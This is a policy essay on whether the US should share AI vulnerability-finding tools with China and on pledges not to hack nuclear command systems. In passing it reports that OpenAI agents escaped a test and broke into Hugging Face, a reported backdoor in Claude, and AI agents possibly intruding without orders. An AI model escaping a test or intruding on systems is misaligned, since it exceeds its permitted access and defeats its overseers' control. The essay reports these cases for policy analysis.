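With a scanning service, the rival would submit a program and get back a list of flaws, while the model stayed on its owner's computers. The service would have to reject programs that the rival hadn't written, since otherwise a hacking unit could submit Windows to find flaws to use in attacks. The rival takes the larger risk, because it has to show its code to the model's owner, which could leave the most useful flaws off the list and keep them for its own use.

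The customer could test whether the owner is hiding flaws by planting some itself. If the owner hid one flaw in five at random, it would have about a 1% chance (0.8^20) of reporting all of 20 planted flaws. But a careful cheat would hide flaws only in the most important systems, and even an honest owner's model would miss some.

A neutral body, perhaps in Switzerland or Singapore, could run the service and keep the customer's code away from the model's owner. But the body would need its own copy of the model, which every capable intelligence agency would try to steal. The customer might also suspect the model itself. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) mentions that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in Anthropic's Claude. The Chinese technology company Alibaba then banned its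 staff from using Claude.

Under supervised access, the rival's engineers would use the model themselves while its developer watched, much as Glasswing partners do. They could ask follow-up questions and confirm each flaw by building an exploit. But they could also keep the exploits or distil the model, and the developer would learn the weaknesses of the rival's systems from its logs.

If the leader handed over the model's weights (its parameters), the rival could scan even its own most secret systems without showing them to anyone. But the transfer would be irreversible and would immediately end the leader's advantage. American developers have kept the weights of their strongest hacking models to themselves. Chinese companies' models are some months behind, but the companies publish the weights for everyone, including Americans, mostly for commercial reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI agents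 got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and according to Xiao an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain them.

### The Singapore request

China's best-known request for help came in spring 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, was hosting a closed *Track 2* dialogue in Singapore, a meeting in which people outside government discuss matters that officials may take up later. A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed the Anthropic officials there for access to Mythos, and the company refused. Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* gives this account, citing the New York Times. The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model* adds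 that Anthropic reportedly refused on the spot. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, attribute the refusal to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the other two articles don't mention.

American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and the White House National Security Council reacted with alarm. That is understandable if China wanted a weapon, but a government that only wanted to check its own banks and power grid would have asked for the same thing. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* reports that Chinese officials did fear someone would use Mythos against them.

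The request was also for one of the most revealing kinds of help, so Anthropic's refusal is only weak evidence about whether it would, for example, report flaws to a Chinese manufacturer. A request for flaw reports would have been harder to refuse, and Washington would have learned more from it about what China wanted.

Access soon became even harder to discuss. No Chinese institution had joined Project Glasswing, and the June export order then barred all foreign users. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026), but in mid-July MacCarthy and Schonander said the model was still limited to approved American users.

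The June order followed a dispute over access to Mythos for SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials accused of having ties to China (reported in the University of Georgia's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy*). If American officials worry that a model might leak to China through an ally, they are very unlikely to approve direct Chinese access. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that Chinese institutions could use American models for defence, but they want to keep the idea off the agenda, citing the consultant Paul Triolo, who calls it "politically radioactive".

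### China's rule on reporting flaws

Flaw reports would be easier to approve, but a Chinese regulation complicates them. It requires makers of network products, which include most software and connected devices, to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. This applies whether a company finds a flaw itself or hears about it from someone else. Three Chinese agencies issued the rule on 12 July 2021, and it took effect on 1 September (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*).

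The two-day deadline for telling the Chinese government about a flaw applies to vendors, according to the article-by-article summary in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. People often describe the rule more broadly. Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021), for instance, says that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. Researchers are instead barred from giving details of a flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. A Chinese researcher can therefore still warn Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, but can't warn an American hospital that runs it.

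The worry is that China will use the reported flaws in attacks. USCC's *China’s Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, concluded that China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, exploits flaws that others have submitted to the government. The main study of the rule, *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), found that information about the flaws goes on to state-sponsored hackers, according to a summary in The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*. This saves the hackers the money and thousands of hours they usually spend looking for zero-days.

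Suppose an American company finds a flaw in a Chinese-made router that people use in both countries. It tells the manufacturer and allows the customary 90 days for a fix. The manufacturer has to tell the ministry within two days, so Chinese intelligence could know about the flaw for up to 88 days before anyone gets a patch. The American company meant to protect both countries but has helped China to attack the United States.

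If only Chinese customers use the router, Chinese hackers can't use the report against targets abroad. The rule therefore does the least harm with specialised Chinese systems, such as the substation program, which are also the systems that public patches don't reach. A leader that wanted to share flaws safely could start with those systems.

The rule also makes it awkward to include Chinese companies in an embargo like the one before the PHP release. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division privately warned the Apache Software Foundation of a severe flaw in Log4j, which a huge number of programs use. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with the division for six months because it hadn't promptly told the ministry too. Alibaba hadn't written Log4j, so the ministry seems to have expected more than the two-day rule requires. A Western project that gives a Chinese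 company an unreleased fix has to assume the company is under the same pressure to tell the ministry.

China has some reason for suspicion too. The United States has no equivalent reporting rule, but its agencies also collect zero-days, which *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) describes as a strategic resource in the competition between the two countries. A Chinese report to an American agency could end up with American hackers.

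Whoever finds a flaw can reduce the risk of its being exploited by writing a patch first and sending it with the report, which is becoming easier now that models can write patches. Intelligence agencies on both sides would then have only until users installed the patch to exploit the flaw. This works best for open-source code. An outsider can seldom patch a closed Chinese program without the manufacturer's help, and asking for help starts the 48 hours within which the manufacturer must report the flaw to the Chinese government.

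### Three nuclear precedents

Rival governments have tried to share protective technology before. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) mentions that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify arms control, such as satellite monitoring and on-site inspection. Three other episodes are closer to sharing a defence, and only one went reasonably well.

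In 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks, later known as *permissive action links*, for American nuclear weapons in Europe so that a thief or a rogue officer couldn't set one off. That December, John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, spoke publicly about such precautions at a conference in Michigan, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would hear about them and adopt similar ones. The United States stood to gain from better Soviet locks because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, and locks don't help anyone attack. The Soviet Union did develop comparable controls, though it is unclear how much American openness contributed.

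American officials shared the idea of the locks but kept the design secret. Secrecy protected their own locks from tampering, and the Soviet Union would hardly have trusted an American lock anyway. The same approach would suit methods for testing AI models and keeping them under control, because a rival can build its own version once it knows what works. It would be less useful for software flaws, since China already knows that scanning code with AI is a good idea.

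In March 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to defend against ballistic missiles, and he later promised to share it with the Soviet Union. When he repeated the promise at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take it seriously, because the United States wouldn't even share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or milking machines. The summit broke down when Gorbachev insisted on confining the programme to the laboratory and Reagan refused.

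Reagan seems to have been sincere, which makes the episode more discouraging. But the shield didn't exist yet, and the decision to hand it over would probably have fallen to a later president, who would have had a working shield and less need for Soviet goodwill. This is Fearon's commitment problem, which sincerity doesn't solve. Gorbachev judged the promise by what the United States was already withholding. Chinese officials could do the same today, since Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China and has barred foreigners from an AI model. Receiving fifty flaw reports this month would probably convince them more than a promise to share a much better defence in 2030.

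The United States and Russia got further with early warning. In June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would exchange data on missile launches. If one country's sensors showed something alarming, its officers could ask the other side what it saw. The two countries had already held a successful trial around New Year 2000, when Russian officers worked beside Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado in case the "millennium bug" in computer dates disrupted warning systems.

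The Moscow centre never opened. The two governments argued about taxes on the equipment and liability for damage while relations between them got worse. Later attempts to revive the plan also failed.

This is the most useful of the three precedents for designing a scanning service, because the two presidents agreed on the purpose and the technology already existed. A scanning service would raise similar but harder legal questions. For example, the two governments would have to agree beforehand on who would pay if a scan crashed a Chinese substation. The Colorado centre had a fixed deadline and a short life, which probably made such questions easier to set aside. A three-month trial on a few agreed programs would therefore have a better chance than a permanent institution.

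### The case for sharing

The main reason to share defences is that it could make the rival less afraid. In the earlier illustrative figures, the rival preferred sabotage to waiting if it put its chance of being overpowered above 40%, and preferred war to waiting if it put that chance above 70%. Help that lowered its estimate from 80% to 60% might therefore prevent a war but not sabotage of the leader's data centres.

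Sharing also reduces the leader's temptation to strike, since each flaw that the rival repairs makes a strike a little less likely to succeed. Sharing works best if it happens gradually, because a steady flow of repairs doesn't create a deadline. If a leader instead promised to hand over its model next January, anyone in its government who favoured a strike could argue for acting before then, as Powell's condition implies.

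The two countries' economies also depend on each other. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the scholars S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who warn that a cyberattack on a large part of China's manufacturing could affect the whole world much as the COVID pandemic did. American companies would run short of parts even if every computer in the United States were secure.

Protection against criminals is probably the easiest argument for shared defences to make to politicians. A gang can use hacked servers in China to attack American hospitals, and the other way round. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for the two countries to cooperate on shared vulnerabilities despite their rivalry. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also considers misuse by non-state groups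 the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. But defences that stop criminals may not stop a state's best hackers, so cooperation against crime would do less to prevent a first strike than its popularity suggests.

### The case against sharing

China is well prepared to use an American flaw-finding tool for attack as well as defence. *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021) describes government-backed competitions that China uses to advance the automatic discovery, patching and exploitation of flaws. But the competitions also weaken the case for refusing to share such a tool, because they suggest that China will eventually build a good one without American help.

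A second objection is that sharing gives up a valuable lead. An Anthropic policy paper, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, argues for keeping that lead. In one of the paper's two scenarios for 2028, the United States locks in its lead in computing power, and in the other, authoritarian governments set the rules for AI. The paper cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will have only 4% of the chipmaker Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. On this view, the American lead is itself a form of protection that helping China would put at risk.

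In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes one of the paper's assumptions. Anthropic expects that a government with a new AI capability, such as finding vulnerabilities, could use it in the field within weeks. Ding has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies, including electricity, and found that they took much longer to spread through economies and armed forces.

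Ding is probably right about armies, but hacking units already work with software and could start using a better model on the day they got it. Sharing a strong model would therefore help a rival's hackers immediately. However, if Chinese developers are about seven months behind, the United States gives up at most about seven months of advantage by sharing today's model, and much less by sharing only the patches it produces.

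Both governments worry that sharing defences could enable espionage. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to help build its K3 model, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. Under supervised access, a company that wanted to do this would have a steady supply of answers from an even stronger model.

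Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. They meant this as a reason for Americans to support the talks, but it also gives China good reason to be careful. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in unofficial dialogues, reports that some Chinese experts fear joint testing could become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese AI companies. These experts would probably regard any deep inspection of a model's parameters and code as crossing a red line. Without such inspection, though, neither side could easily check the other's claims about its models.

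These objections are strong enough to rule out sharing weights or giving Chinese engineers access to the best models, at least for now, but they are much weaker against sharing reports of software flaws. A report that comes with a patch and concerns software only China uses is very hard to use in an attack, and it reveals little except that someone has examined the software.

### Proposals in 2026

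Most American proposals avoid sharing anything that repairs a system. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), who convenes unofficial US–China dialogues for Carnegie, wants the two countries to compare how they test models for extreme risks, such as how to organise *red teams*, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He would not have them share their methods for making models disclose sensitive data, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He also rejects any deal in which Washington relaxes its chip controls in return for Chinese safety measures.

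Singer thinks the conversation has become possible because China now takes extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for them, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. This suggests that the United States would lose less by sharing testing methods than it would have a few years ago, since Chinese researchers already have good ones.

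MacCarthy and Schonander would go slightly further and include ways to harden systems against attack. They want technical experts to meet regularly, with neither side making its safety work conditional on what the other does. This avoids Gorbachev's problem, because neither side has to trust the other's promises. It also limits the exchange to what each side would share without getting anything in return, which probably excludes the most valuable flaws it has found.

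*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) proposes that both countries publish their latest research on aligning and controlling AI models. The think tank believes the United States might benefit even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their open-weight models safer. The reasoning behind the nuclear locks was similar. The think tank still wants American companies to guard their other technology from China.

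The US government's own suggestion was closer to sharing defences. Before talks in September, it floated asking American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, The Jerusalem Post reported, citing an anonymous source. Companies could act faster than governments, but Chinese ones would still have to obey the 48-hour rule.

On the Chinese side, Xiao proposes that the two governments notify each other of AI vulnerabilities and name emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. She also suggests that they agree on categories of protected infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. She asks Washington to avoid new sanctions just before talks, and admits that Beijing hasn't publicly set out a clear agenda.

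China's state broadcaster took a harder line. In a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the September talks, it called for distinguishing genuine security threats from technological competition, according to the Center for American Progress. It also argued that the United States should investigate its own AI companies and submit them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply to a model like Mythos, which is both a commercial product and a possible weapon.

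By November the governments had agreed on something close to Singer's proposal. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a new dialogue in Shenzhen to exchange testing methods, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After President Trump met President Xi there, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

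Better tests can help a government recognise a dangerous model, but they don't make a substation more secure. The most practical next step would be to send reports of software flaws through Xiao's contact points, starting with software that only the receiving country uses and including a patch wherever possible. Neither government would have to reveal a model or trust the other's promises, and either could stop at any time. Chinese engineers could check each report themselves, although they wouldn't know what the Americans had left out.

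## Pledges not to attack nuclear command systems

Telling a rival about flaws in its nuclear command systems (NC3) is a poor way to protect them. If an American official told China about a flaw in its launch network, that would reveal that Americans had broken into the network or at least had a copy of its software. China would also be very unlikely to let foreign engineers scan the network. A rival could instead promise not to break into these systems. Governments have issued several similar-sounding statements since 2024, but none of the statements includes that promise.

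### From the warning to the order

Suppose a country launches missiles at the United States. Satellites see the heat of the rocket engines within a minute or two, and radars on the ground pick up the warheads later. Officers judge whether the attack is real and connect the president to military advisers. If the president orders retaliation, the crews of missiles, bombers and submarines receive the order and check a code to make sure it is genuine. A missile from Russia or China takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine off the coast may take less than half that, so all of this has to happen in minutes.

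Researchers from the United States and China wrote the most detailed public study of how hacking could disturb this process between the two countries. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) defines NC3 broadly enough to include supporting systems such as power supplies, which may be easier to attack than the launch network itself. According to the study, engineers have upgraded and patched NC3 piecemeal over many years, mixing old equipment with new, and even the few people with clearance to see all of it struggle to understand how it fits together or where it is vulnerable. In 2013 a Pentagon advisory board warned that most American nuclear systems had never been fully tested against the most capable hackers.

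An intruder could try to hide a real attack, fake one, or delay an order. General James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, argued in 2015 that hackers might cause a false warning that could lead to a nuclear launch. Equipment also fails by accident. In October 2010 a hardware fault cut an American air base's normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour. This had no consequences in peacetime, but in a crisis the crews would first have asked whether China or Russia had done it.

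### Why spying looks like preparation for an attack

A government has good reasons to look inside a rival's NC3. It could learn that an attack is coming, or that an alarming movement of bombers is only an exercise. Levite and colleagues add that a state might let its rival notice an intrusion so that the rival doubts its own weapons and behaves more cautiously.

But spying and sabotage require much the same access. "When you are in, you are in," a veteran hacker told Levite and colleagues. A program that copies data may later be able to delete it, and defenders who find the program can't know which its owner intends.

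A second difficulty is that some systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. James Acton, a nuclear-policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, examined this *entanglement* in a 2018 article. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear missiles but also detect conventional ones. In January 2020, they gave American troops in Iraq time to shelter from an Iranian attack. In a war over Taiwan, China might therefore want to disable the satellites so that its conventional missiles could hit American bases. Officials in Washington would see only that they were losing their warning of a nuclear attack.

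The danger exists in the other direction too. China has missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and an American attack on the network that controls them might unintentionally cut off nuclear units. Chinese officers might reasonably conclude that a disarming strike had begun. The US government said in 2018 that it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on its command or warning systems, so misreading the purpose of such an attack could be extremely dangerous.

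### An intrusion discovered in a crisis

In a hypothetical crisis, China has been blockading Taiwan for a week and American warships are on their way. A technician in Colorado finds an unfamiliar program on a computer that relays data from early-warning satellites. The program has been there for 14 months and seems only to have copied data, but its owner could also use it to shut the relay down.

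A Chinese intelligence unit might have installed the program in quieter times to get advance notice of an American attack, without China's president ever hearing of it. Levite and colleagues point out that hacking operations and nuclear command are run by separate, secretive organisations, and that senior leaders may not realise what nuclear risks the hackers are taking.

The Americans could remove the program, but that might mean taking the relay offline during a crisis. The program's owner would also notice, and might use any other hidden programs before losing those too. If the Americans left the program in place to monitor it, they would be relying on a warning system that someone else might be able to switch off.

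Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), doubts that calling Beijing would help. Chinese officials didn't answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and she expects that nobody would talk until the top leaders had settled on a response, which might take days. Even if someone answered and denied everything, that person might not know about the program.

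Meanwhile the Americans would probably prepare for the worst by dispersing bombers and sending more submarines to sea. China would see by satellite that the United States was raising its nuclear readiness during a dispute over Taiwan, for no obvious reason. It might then move its mobile launchers out of their garrisons, which would seem to confirm American fears. As in Schelling's spiral, each side's precautions would alarm the other, even though neither had planned to attack.

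AI could make the same crisis faster and harder to interpret. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, also quoted by AsiaOne, warns that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. AI agents could carry out the original intrusion without orders from either government. In July, for example, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test broke into Hugging Face.

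As models improve, more groups will also have the skill to cause such a crisis. Levite and colleagues recall that the hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics planted false clues pointing to North Korea, and that investigators eventually traced the attack to Russia. The officials in this example would need to know who was responsible much sooner.

### Three promises that sound alike

Commentators often treat three different promises as one. In a *human-control pledge*, a state promises that people, not machines, will decide whether to use its nuclear weapons. In an *AI-free command pledge*, it promises to keep all AI out of its own NC3, even software that only sorts data for the people who decide. In a *no-attack pledge*, it promises not to attack the other side's NC3.

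A state could keep any one of these pledges and break the others. A president who personally ordered hackers to blind China's warning satellites would still be keeping a pledge of human control. A government could also keep a pledge not to attack other states' command systems while filling its own command centres with AI.

The human-control pledge is also weaker than it sounds. An officer who has four minutes to act and sees a 97% probability of attack on a screen still makes the decision, but is unlikely to reject the machine's assessment. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI elsewhere in the system may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. Keeping AI out altogether would prevent this, but Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both the United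 States and China showed signs of building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

Only a no-attack pledge would address the intrusion in Colorado. The recent statements between the nuclear powers compare as follows.

| Statement | People decide | No AI in one's own NC3 | No attacks on the other side's NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Yes, on nuclear use | No | No |
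| Trump and Xi, September 2026 | In general terms, in China's account | No | No |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Yes, on major military operations, in Bessent's account | No | No |
| Trump, Xi and Putin, 19 November 2026 | No | No | No |

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement doesn't bind either country, but it is the clearest of the four commitments because both sides knew which decision they meant.

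The September 2026 summit in Washington produced the AI dialogue and the incident channel (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026), but no limits on the use of AI. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that the Chinese summary of the meeting also said AI must remain under human control. Lonergan notes that none of this came with enforcement or verification, and suggests judging it as a *confidence-building measure*, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and so less likely to go to war by accident.

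After an intrusion, an American official could use such a channel to ask about the program in Colorado, and a Chinese official could explain that a unit had exceeded its orders. But a channel for AI incidents may not cover an intrusion by human hackers, and at first nobody would know whether an AI was involved. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

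Bessent told CNBC that the November understanding was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This wording covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer than the 2024 sentence. A quiet intrusion into a warning network might not count as a major military operation. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

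The declaration by the United States, China and Russia on 19 November does not mention cyberattacks, AI or command systems. It was the likeliest place for a promise about NC3, because all three countries joined it. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the text, which has four points. The first three concern United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks.

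The leaders didn't set a date for the dialogue, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way talks on reducing nuclear arsenals, arguing that its own is much smaller. That objection wouldn't apply to talks about not interfering with each other's warning systems, so the new dialogue would still be a sensible place to propose them.

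No nuclear-armed state seems to have made a public no-attack pledge that names NC3. Russia and China came closest in 2015, when they promised not to launch computer attacks on each other's information resources. That promise is broad enough that it presumably covers nuclear command. Security researchers have since reported Chinese hackers targeting Russian defence institutes. A promise not to hack each other at all was probably too ambitious for two countries that spy heavily.

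Experts have proposed narrower versions. Jiang and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems on its own initiative. This would reduce the risk of an accident, but a person could still order an attack. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, goes further in a reply published with Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. He wants the two countries to promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3 at all.

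Kahl's version would still allow human hackers to interfere with nuclear command systems, and the victim could seldom tell whether they had used an AI model to find the way in. It would be simpler to prohibit interference by any means. Neither government has publicly endorsed the more modest proposals from Jiang and Sisson.

### What earlier agreements did

Three earlier agreements each resemble part of a no-attack pledge. In December 1988, India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors and enrichment plants. They have exchanged lists of the covered sites every 1 January since 1992, even after the Kargil war of 1999. The agreement doesn't provide for inspections, and in the first exchange each side reportedly left a plant off its list.

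The agreement has lasted partly because it requires so little. Neither country had much to gain from spreading radioactive dust over a region they share. It also covers buildings whose destruction everyone would notice. An enemy would learn little from a list of buildings that it couldn't learn from satellite images, but a list of the computers in a launch network would be extremely useful to a hacker.

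The United States and the Soviet Union came closer to such a pledge in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", mainly the satellites used to count missiles. Later arms treaties repeated the ban, even after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026, and China never joined any of them.

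The ban protected the machines each superpower used to watch the other, and both had reason to respect it. A country that blinded the other's satellites would have lost the treaty's limits on missiles, and perhaps its own satellites too. Interference was also fairly easy to notice, although its cause was not always clear. In 1975 intense infrared light dazzled American warning satellites over the Soviet Union, and some Americans suspected a laser, but the Pentagon concluded that the light came from burning gas pipelines. An intrusion into NC3 would be much harder to notice than a dazzled satellite, and intrusions can last for years.

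The third precedent deals directly with hacking. In 2015, experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the United Nations that a state should not conduct cyber operations that violate its obligations under international law and intentionally damage another state's critical infrastructure or stop it from serving the public. The General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. The norm is voluntary, and each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical.

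This norm leaves out a great deal, including the activities of a group of hackers that Microsoft named *Volt Typhoon* in 2023. In February 2024 American agencies said that the group worked for the Chinese state and had broken into communications, energy, transport and water networks in the United States, including in Guam, which has important American military bases. It had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The hackers mostly used tools already on the victims' machines, which made them difficult to find, and they collected little that an ordinary spy would want. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt the networks in a future crisis or war. China denied any involvement.

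If the agencies were right, Volt Typhoon violated the spirit of the norm but perhaps not its wording, because the hackers hadn't damaged anything yet. NC3 may also fall outside the norm because a missile-warning network doesn't provide a service to the public in the ordinary sense. A no-attack pledge would therefore have to cover access as well as damage, and name nuclear command explicitly.

### Terms for a no-attack pledge

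A usable pledge between the United States and China might have five terms:

- Neither state will disable, alter or deceive the other's missile-warning sensors, nuclear command centres or links to nuclear forces, in peace or in a conventional war, with or without AI.
- Neither will keep software inside those systems, even to collect intelligence.
- Only the head of government may approve an operation against a network that serves both nuclear and conventional forces.
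- A state that finds an intrusion may report it privately, and the other must look into it within a day and withdraw any software of its own, without having to admit anything.
- Each state is responsible for its contractors and proxies, and must act against anyone it knows to be attacking NC3 from its territory.

Levite and colleagues considered three ways to define which systems a pledge would cover. The two states could agree on a general description, as in the first term above, or each could give the other a list of its most sensitive components. They could also leave the boundary undefined and let each side object whenever it found an intruder somewhere important, and the intruder would then be expected to leave.

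A list of protected systems would prevent arguments but would help hackers choose targets. A general description reveals nothing, but leaves room for disputes over borderline cases, such as whether a power station that supplies a command bunker counts. Objecting to intrusions case by case reveals only that the victim has found the intruder and considers the system important. A general description combined with private objections seems the best compromise, and would let the two governments settle difficult cases as they arose.

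Intelligence agencies would resist the ban on spying more than any other term. The ban also has a less obvious drawback. Suppose that in a crisis a government puts the chance that its rival is about to attack at 10%. A rival that intended to attack would have, say, a 90% chance of already having software in the warning network. If spying on such networks is common, a rival with no plan to attack might have a 60% chance of having software there too. By Bayes' rule, finding the software should then raise the government's estimate from 10% to only about 14%.

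Now suppose that a pledge has made spying rare, so a peaceful rival has only a 10% chance of being in the network. The same discovery should raise the estimate to 50%, above the 40% threshold at which striking first became the better choice in the earlier example. If defenders found every intrusion, discoveries would fall from 63% of such crises to 18%, but each one would be more frightening.

The third and fourth terms are partly meant to limit this danger. If one official explains an intrusion and the software is gone the next day, the victim has some evidence that the intrusion wasn't the start of an attack. In a similar agreement in 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately if it detected signs of interference with its warning systems or related communications that could create a risk of nuclear war. China isn't a party to that agreement,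 and a US-Chinese version would be a modest first step even if the two countries never agreed on the rest.

Dual-use networks cause the hardest disagreement. Suppose China declared that the entire network commanding its missiles was nuclear. The pledge would then bar the United States from attacking a network that also commands the conventional missiles threatening its aircraft carriers, and no American president would accept that. But if the pledge covered only purely nuclear systems, it would leave out the shared satellites and command links, where a misunderstanding is most likely.

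Requiring the head of government's approval avoids having to settle this in advance. It would still allow an attack on a dual-use network, but a commander trying to disable a missile brigade couldn't cut off nuclear units unless a president had considered it first. Levite and colleagues suggest a similar rule for operations against NC3 in general.

Sun Chenghao, a Chinese scholar who also responds to Sisson's essay, thinks it is often not technically feasible to tell nuclear and conventional delivery systems apart. He would focus on helping governments judge in real time what an activation means. That is sensible advice for an ambiguous missile launch, but such judgments depend on the sensors that an intruder may have compromised.

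Responsibility for proxies and third parties would matter more as AI spreads. A terrorist group, or a state that wanted the United States and China to fight, could break into one country's NC3 and leave clues pointing to the other. In the study by Levite and colleagues, the Americans stressed the countries' shared interest in controlling such groups, while the Chinese doubted this was feasible in the political climate of the time. A government can't guarantee that nobody will misuse a computer on its territory, but it can promise to investigate quickly. A visible effort to help the victim would also be some evidence of innocence.

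### The verification objection

Chinese participants in that study generally welcomed a formal commitment to stay out of NC3, while most of the American experts thought it unwise or impractical. Their doubts are understandable, because such a commitment would be hard to verify. An inspector can count missile silos, but can't search a foreign intelligence agency for every program it has hidden in someone else's network, and inspecting the victim's network would reveal its weaknesses. China would also be promising to restrain offensive cyber forces that it doesn't publicly acknowledge having.

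The United States may also have more to lose from such a pledge. Its officials have never formally accepted that China should be able to destroy American cities in retaliation, which is one reason some of them favour damage limitation. They might give up a valuable way of finding Chinese launchers in a war in return for a promise they couldn't check. A Chinese official could answer that the pledge is necessary because the United States wants to be able to find those launchers.

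Past promises about hacking are not very encouraging. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments wouldn't conduct or knowingly support the theft of companies' secrets by computer. Levite and colleagues report that Americans in particular later alleged the agreement was no longer being kept. A nuclear promise from 1998 was even weaker. The United States and China announced that they wouldn't target their strategic nuclear weapons at each other, but nobody could verify this, and crews could have changed the targets back in minutes.

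The best reply is that a pledge can restrain a state's own forces even if the other side can't check whether it is being kept. Hacking units plan operations, request money and ask lawyers for approval. Once a president has promised to stay out of Chinese NC3, a military lawyer can object to a plan that would break the promise, and an ambitious unit can't install a program on its own initiative and explain it later. The program in Colorado was dangerous partly because China's leaders might not have known about it.

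Levite and colleagues propose five kinds of review for every cyber operation, covering policy, technical effects, the chain of command, intelligence and law. A government could do this in secret without any agreement, but each side would be less likely to exaggerate the threat if it knew roughly how the other made such decisions. American experts in the study especially doubted that Chinese hackers had rigorous political oversight, so a description of the Chinese procedure might reassure them more than another promise.

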